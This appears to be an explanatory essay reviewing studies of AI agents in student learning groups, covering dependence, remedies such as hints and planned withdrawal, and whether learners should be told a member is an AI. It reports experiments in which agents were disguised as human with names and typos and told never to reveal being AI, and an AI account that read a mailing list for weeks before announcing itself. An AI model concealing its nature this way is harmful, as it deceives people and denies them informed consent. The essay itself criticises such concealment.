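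By contrast, Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that undergraduates who could use AI while studying a new topic and writing an essay did better on tests taken without it. The advantage was smaller a week later, lasting for students who used the AI as a tutor and fading for those who had it write for them. Students chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed from the start, but access to AI does not always make learners dependent.

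### Whose work is it?

Learners may also hand in good work that they had little part in producing. In Yu and colleagues' pilot, 52 undergraduates completed 61 sessions in which they advised a fictional city council on whether AI tutors should partly replace teachers. On scales from 0 to 100, their arguments averaged 70.3 for defensibility but only 27.8 for ownership. Each student worked alone with an AI adviser, so this too is indirect evidence about groups.

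The ownership score depends partly on how much the final text differs from the AI's suggestions, with penalties for copying, so it cannot distinguish a sentence the student copied without thinking from one the student kept after careful thought. The final stage also encouraged copying by showing the AI's finished draft beside the space for the student's own recommendation. That stage accounted for 78% of all pasting, although some of the pasted text may have come from students' own notes, which were on the same screen. The pilot had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the AI caused the low ownership, but it does show that a teacher who marks only the final text could miss the problem.

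Members of student debate teams also described a growing reliance on AI in *Breaking Barriers or Building Dependency?* (2025). One said that it gave so many answers that "our team skips the thinking phase", and another said that "the arguments didn't come from me." In *Designing AI Peers for Collaborative Mathematical Problem Solving with Middle School Students*, the AI peers helped groups finish faster, but one child said, "I want it to work with me, not just do it for me". The children also rated the social appeal of their group lower with AI peers than without them (5.21 compared with 6.50). These comments don't measure what the students could do alone, but learners who notice they are handing over their thinking may be willing to accept limits on the agent.

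### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to ask learners for their own attempt first. Kevin and Stuart could each post a ranking before Bob says anything. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) cites evidence from mathematics that individuals did better on a later test if they had tried the practice problems before getting AI help. In *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence* (2026), classroom groups reasoned together before consulting AI at two set points. The paper recommends this order, but it did not compare different timings and calls for a systematic comparison. The survival exercise doesn't provide one because everyone ranked the items alone first, whether or not their group had an agent.

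An agent that joins late may also lead the group to reconsider its options just as it is about to decide. *Too Late to Prune* (2026) gave teams an AI assistant while they searched for ideas, while they selected one, throughout, or not at all. Teams that first got the assistant during selection kept searching for ideas. For learners with ten minutes to agree, it may be better to bring the agent in after the individual attempts but well before the final choice.

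Another remedy is for the agent to give hints instead of answers. Designers have to build this in, because models tend to explain or solve. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee and Park, 2026) classified 14,637 replies to 203 students on a university AI course and found that more than 95% gave explanations or solutions. *ProofPaths* (2026) summarises a study by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted GPT-4 improved high-school students' mathematics practice but lowered their results in a later exam without it, while teacher-designed hints reduced the harm.

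*Beyond Access* (2026) compared guided AI help, unrestricted AI help and no AI among statistics students. On the last of three quizzes taken without help, the guided group scored 23 points higher than the group without AI and 16 points higher than the unrestricted group, though the 16-point difference could be due to chance. The final exam results followed the same pattern but were also inconclusive. The guided group had no consistent advantage during practice, so practice scores alone would not have given a teacher a reason to prefer guidance.

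No group study seems to have compared giving learners hints with giving them answers. Daryanto and colleagues' AI gave hints in all three arrangements, so their results don't show whether the hints reduced reliance. Students could also bypass the hints by revealing the code one step at a time.

A designer could instead limit the agent's knowledge, so that learners have a reason to check it. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) gave individual adults two AI peers running on GPT-5.2. One made arithmetic mistakes and the other made conceptual ones, and participants knew about these weaknesses. After short lessons on two problems, participants solved similar problems without help.

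| Support during the lesson | Correct answers without help |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Two error-prone peers | 48% |
| A tutor | 59% |
| The tutor and both peers | 65% |

People who had only the two peers did not do reliably better than people with no support, and adding the peers to the tutor did not reliably improve on the tutor alone. People with no support also had no lesson or feedback, so even the tutor's advantage may partly reflect extra time on the problem. Only 315 of the 614 people recruited passed the researchers' checks, and each answered just two test questions. The experiment is still a fair test of error-prone peers, because it measured what people could do afterwards. But people who had only these peers found the test easier than those with a tutor or no support did, despite doing little better than those with no support, which suggests that error-prone peers can make learners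 overconfident.

The agent could also ask learners to teach it. If Bob said that it didn't understand why anyone would want an empty lighter, Kevin and Stuart would have to explain the spark. Older teachable agents, such as Betty's Brain, showed that students can learn by explaining ideas to software and correcting its mistakes. It is harder to keep a language model ignorant, and *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that if the supposed novice is too competent, learners may stop explaining and checking and accept its answers. The AI peers at the middle-school camp had different levels of skill to encourage children to discuss methods, yet the children still felt that the peers were doing the work. The camp study did not compare these peers with more knowledgeable ones, and no test of a teachable agent in a group of learners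 was found.

Finally, the agent can withdraw according to a plan. *LearnAdapt Praxis* (2026) describes a system for individual adults that limits help once the learner starts an independent attempt at a new task. The system does not estimate whether the learner is ready, and its developers do not present it as a validated way to fade support. The decline in help from SAGE's agents may simply have followed the lesson plan. In studies of groups, Agostini and colleagues removed ChatGPT all at once between two tasks, and *Too Late to Prune* did the same with some teams between searching for ideas and selecting one. Neither study compared gradual with abrupt withdrawal or tested learners weeks later.

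A teacher can at least tell learners in advance that the agent will be withdrawn. If Kevin and Stuart know they will face the desert problem without Bob, they have more reason to ask Bob why the steel wool matters than where to rank it.

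## Should learners be told that a member is an AI?

Kevin and Stuart can prepare to work without Bob only if they know that Bob is an AI. The adults who did the survival exercise did not know when a group member was an AI. Yan and colleagues told them that they would work with two other "students" recruited online, which was untrue in every group with an AI agent.

That made sense for an experiment, but in a class, learners should normally know from the start which member is an AI. The main objection to labelling the AI is that the label may lead learners to dismiss its good ideas or trust its bad ones. Some evidence supports this, but it does not show how much a label would harm a learning group.

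### Why and how researchers hide the agent

Yan and colleagues wanted to see how people respond to an agent's ideas when they judge the ideas rather than their source. If Kevin knows that Bob is an AI, he may reject an objection to the compass because a machine wrote it, or accept it because he assumes the machine knows best. Either reaction would make it harder to measure the effect of the objection itself. People who know they are in a study of AI may also behave as they think the researchers expect.

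To disguise the agents, every member of a group, human or AI, was named Kevin, Stuart or Bob. The agents wrote casually and in the first person, with fillers and occasional typos, because earlier research had found that people often take such features as signs of a human author. They were also instructed not to mention being an AI.

The random timer that limited the agents' messages was also meant to disguise the agents as human. Before choosing it, Yan and colleagues tried fixed turns, fixed intervals and agents that only reacted to messages. Five researchers judged how natural each version seemed and whether the agent might dominate. The random timer came closest to the way people write in a chat.

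Everyone learned about the agents in a debriefing at the end. In the 905-person study, the researchers explained the deception and the reasons for it, and gave participants contact details and sources of support. They report no complaints. But these participants were paid adults who had spent ten minutes with strangers. Students might react differently if they learned that a classmate they had confided in for a term was software.

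### Could people tell?

After the discussion, participants said whether they thought each teammate was human or an AI, or that they were not sure.

| Study | AI teammates whom people called AI | Human teammates whom people called AI |
|---|---|---|
| Survival exercise | 28.8% (contrarian), 28.3% (supportive) | Not given alongside |
| Car dilemma | 23.7% (contrarian), 28.8% (supportive) | Not given alongside |
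| 905-person study, all three tasks | 30.8% | 27.6% |

The studies probably share some participants, so the similar figures are not three independent results. Jin and colleagues conclude from the low rates in the car dilemma that most people did not consciously recognise the agent.

The first column is the true positive rate, the share of AIs that people correctly identify. The last column is the false alarm rate, the share of humans they mistake for AIs. It is just as important, because the true positive rate alone doesn't measure how well people tell AIs from humans. Suppose 30% of people correctly identify Bob as an AI. If 30% also call Stuart, who is human, an AI, they may as well be guessing, but if only 5% do, some of them have noticed a real difference.

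In the 905-person study, participants identified AI teammates as AI only 3.2 percentage points more often than they misidentified human teammates as AI, and the confidence intervals overlap. At these rates, a person with one AI and one human teammate who calls one of them an AI will be right about 53% of the time. Detection did not vary reliably with the task or the type of group, so even the blunt contrarian AI was not reliably easier to detect.

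People answered "not sure" in 16.7% of judgments, and Yan and colleagues counted these answers as wrong. This is reasonable for counting how many agents people identified, but being unsure is different from suspecting nothing. If "not sure" counts as suspicion, people had doubts about roughly 48% of AI teammates and 44% of human ones. Participants had trouble telling agents from people, but many were suspicious of both.

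The scoring matters more for the study's detection index, which combines both kinds of correct answer:

index = share of AIs called AI + share of humans called human − 1

A score of 0 is meant to represent chance. Without the researchers' small smoothing adjustment, the overall rates give 0.308 + 0.558 − 1 = −0.13, which looks worse than guessing. Leaving out the "not sure" answers raises the score to about 0.04, so someone who admits to being unsure scores lower than someone who guesses at random.

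Yan and colleagues use this index to argue that the personas affected people whether or not they recognised the agent. The index supports that claim only weakly, because it counts doubt as error. They also found that differences between conditions in psychological safety and satisfaction varied with the index, although people consistently gave higher ratings with supportive agents than with contrarian ones.

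### What concealment takes away

The contrarian agent, Bob, ends one of his published messages about steel wool with "Trust me." A classmate who wrote this might mean that they have lit a fire that way. Bob has never lit a fire, so the phrase adds nothing to his argument, but Kevin cannot discount it for that reason if he thinks Bob is a person.

Knowing that Bob is an AI would also help Kevin question him. Kevin could keep asking for reasons without worrying about Bob's feelings, and he would know to check Bob's claims, because language models sometimes make things up and state them confidently. Stuart might find it easier to challenge software than a stranger who seems to know about survival.

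Learners may also want to refuse to work with an AI. Some won't want a company's model to process what they write, and others may prefer to argue with people. They cannot refuse if they don't know that a member is an AI.

Chen and colleagues argue that hiding which members are AIs suppresses a protective tendency, because players in most of their tangram sessions were less willing to adopt wording they thought came from an AI. However, the players had to guess which partners were AIs, and disliking a partner's wording may have led them to guess that the partner was an AI.

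Concealment can also be unfair to the human members. If learners suspect that any teammate could be an AI, they may mistake a person for one and discount that person's ideas. Stuart, for example, might write stiffly because he is nervous or English is his second language. Clearly labeling Bob as the AI would protect Stuart from that suspicion, if everyone trusts the labels.

### What a label may cost

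Labels also have a drawback, because people may judge the same contribution differently once they think an AI wrote it. Yan and colleagues cite earlier research in which suspicion of AI authorship lowered satisfaction even when communication improved. Seniors in the power-imbalanced groups may have dismissed juniors' private messages because they suspected an AI wrote them. A learning group might ignore Bob's correct point about the steel wool for the same reason.

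A label can also make people trust an agent too much. In the study by Agostini and colleagues, many groups of trainee teachers consulted ChatGPT as an expert, despite instructions to treat it as a colleague. So the label might weaken Bob's influence in one group and strengthen it in another.

To measure these effects, researchers would have to give groups the same task and the same agent, but label the agent as an AI in only some groups. Yan and colleagues call for such a comparison, but there seems to be none yet for peer agents in learning groups. This also limits the evidence on roles, because the contrarian agent associated with the largest improvement in the survival exercise was not labelled as an AI, and a labelled version might do better or worse.

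Yan and colleagues also argue that disclosure alone is not enough, because an agent's tone affects people even when they know it is an AI. Their experiment cannot show this, since they did not tell anyone about the agents before the discussion. Song and colleagues provide better evidence, because a group of agents in their study swayed people who knew the agents were AI. A label gives learners a reason to be careful, but a bad argument can still mislead them and a rude message can still bother them.

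Learners might therefore need to know Bob's instructions as well as that he is an AI. Disclosing the instructions is harder to get right, because if Kevin knows that Bob has to disagree with everyone, he can dismiss every objection as something Bob was told to say. A teacher could label Bob as an AI from the start, explain that he may have been given a particular role, and reveal the exact instructions after the discussion. The group could then decide which of his objections were good.

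### Consent in research and in class

The survival study describes the hidden agent as "both a research method and a design blueprint", with possible uses in healthcare simulations and professional education. But Jin and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, write that transparency and informed consent are essential in real educational use. Their position is stronger, because most of the reasons that can justify concealment in an experiment don't apply in an ordinary lesson.

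An ethics committee had approved the experiments' procedure, and the participants were adults who had agreed to take part in a study. Their consent was incomplete because they did not know about the agents, so the researchers had to debrief them. The deception was brief and served to answer a question that would have been difficult to study openly.

A student in a class may be a child, may need the grade, and may work with the same group for months. Without a debriefing, that student might never find out that a group member was an AI. Teachers have no evidence that hiding the agent will improve discussion, and those who want to study hidden agents should follow the same safeguards as any other researcher.

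Researchers could take a middle course, similar to the one in the tangram game, by telling everyone that some groups include an agent, asking for consent, and identifying the agents afterwards. Participants would know what they had agreed to, but they might become more suspicious of one another.

Telling people about an agent does not mean they have consented to it. An AI account announced itself to the mailing list of the Association of Internet Researchers on 15 October 2026, in Velvet Vale's *Introduction* (2026), after reading members' messages for several weeks. One member replied that the person behind the account should explain the experiment so that others could make an informed choice. Another wrote that they did not consent to an AI agent taking in the list's messages. According to the Chinese-language article 字母榜's *AI混进学术圈，人类第一反应是“叫家长”* (2026), the moderators had already refused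 the account once, and they removed it that day. The disclosure was honest, but it came too late for members to keep their earlier messages from the agent.

The law may also require disclosure. Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must ensure that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. People must receive this information by the first interaction. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies this duty from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since reconsidered parts of the timetable, so schools should check the current text.

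An agent with a human name, deliberate typos and instructions never to admit that it is an AI would be hard to reconcile with that duty. The Act excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research. This exclusion may cover some experiments but not ordinary teaching. A university that builds an agent and runs it under its own name can count as the provider, so it cannot assume that the duty falls only on the company that made the language model.

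Telling students that Bob is an AI does not by itself give them a way to refuse to work with it. Students usually can't leave a compulsory lesson the way a member of a mailing list can unsubscribe. Teachers who use a peer agent should therefore offer a human-only group doing the same task, without making students justify their choice or lose marks for it.
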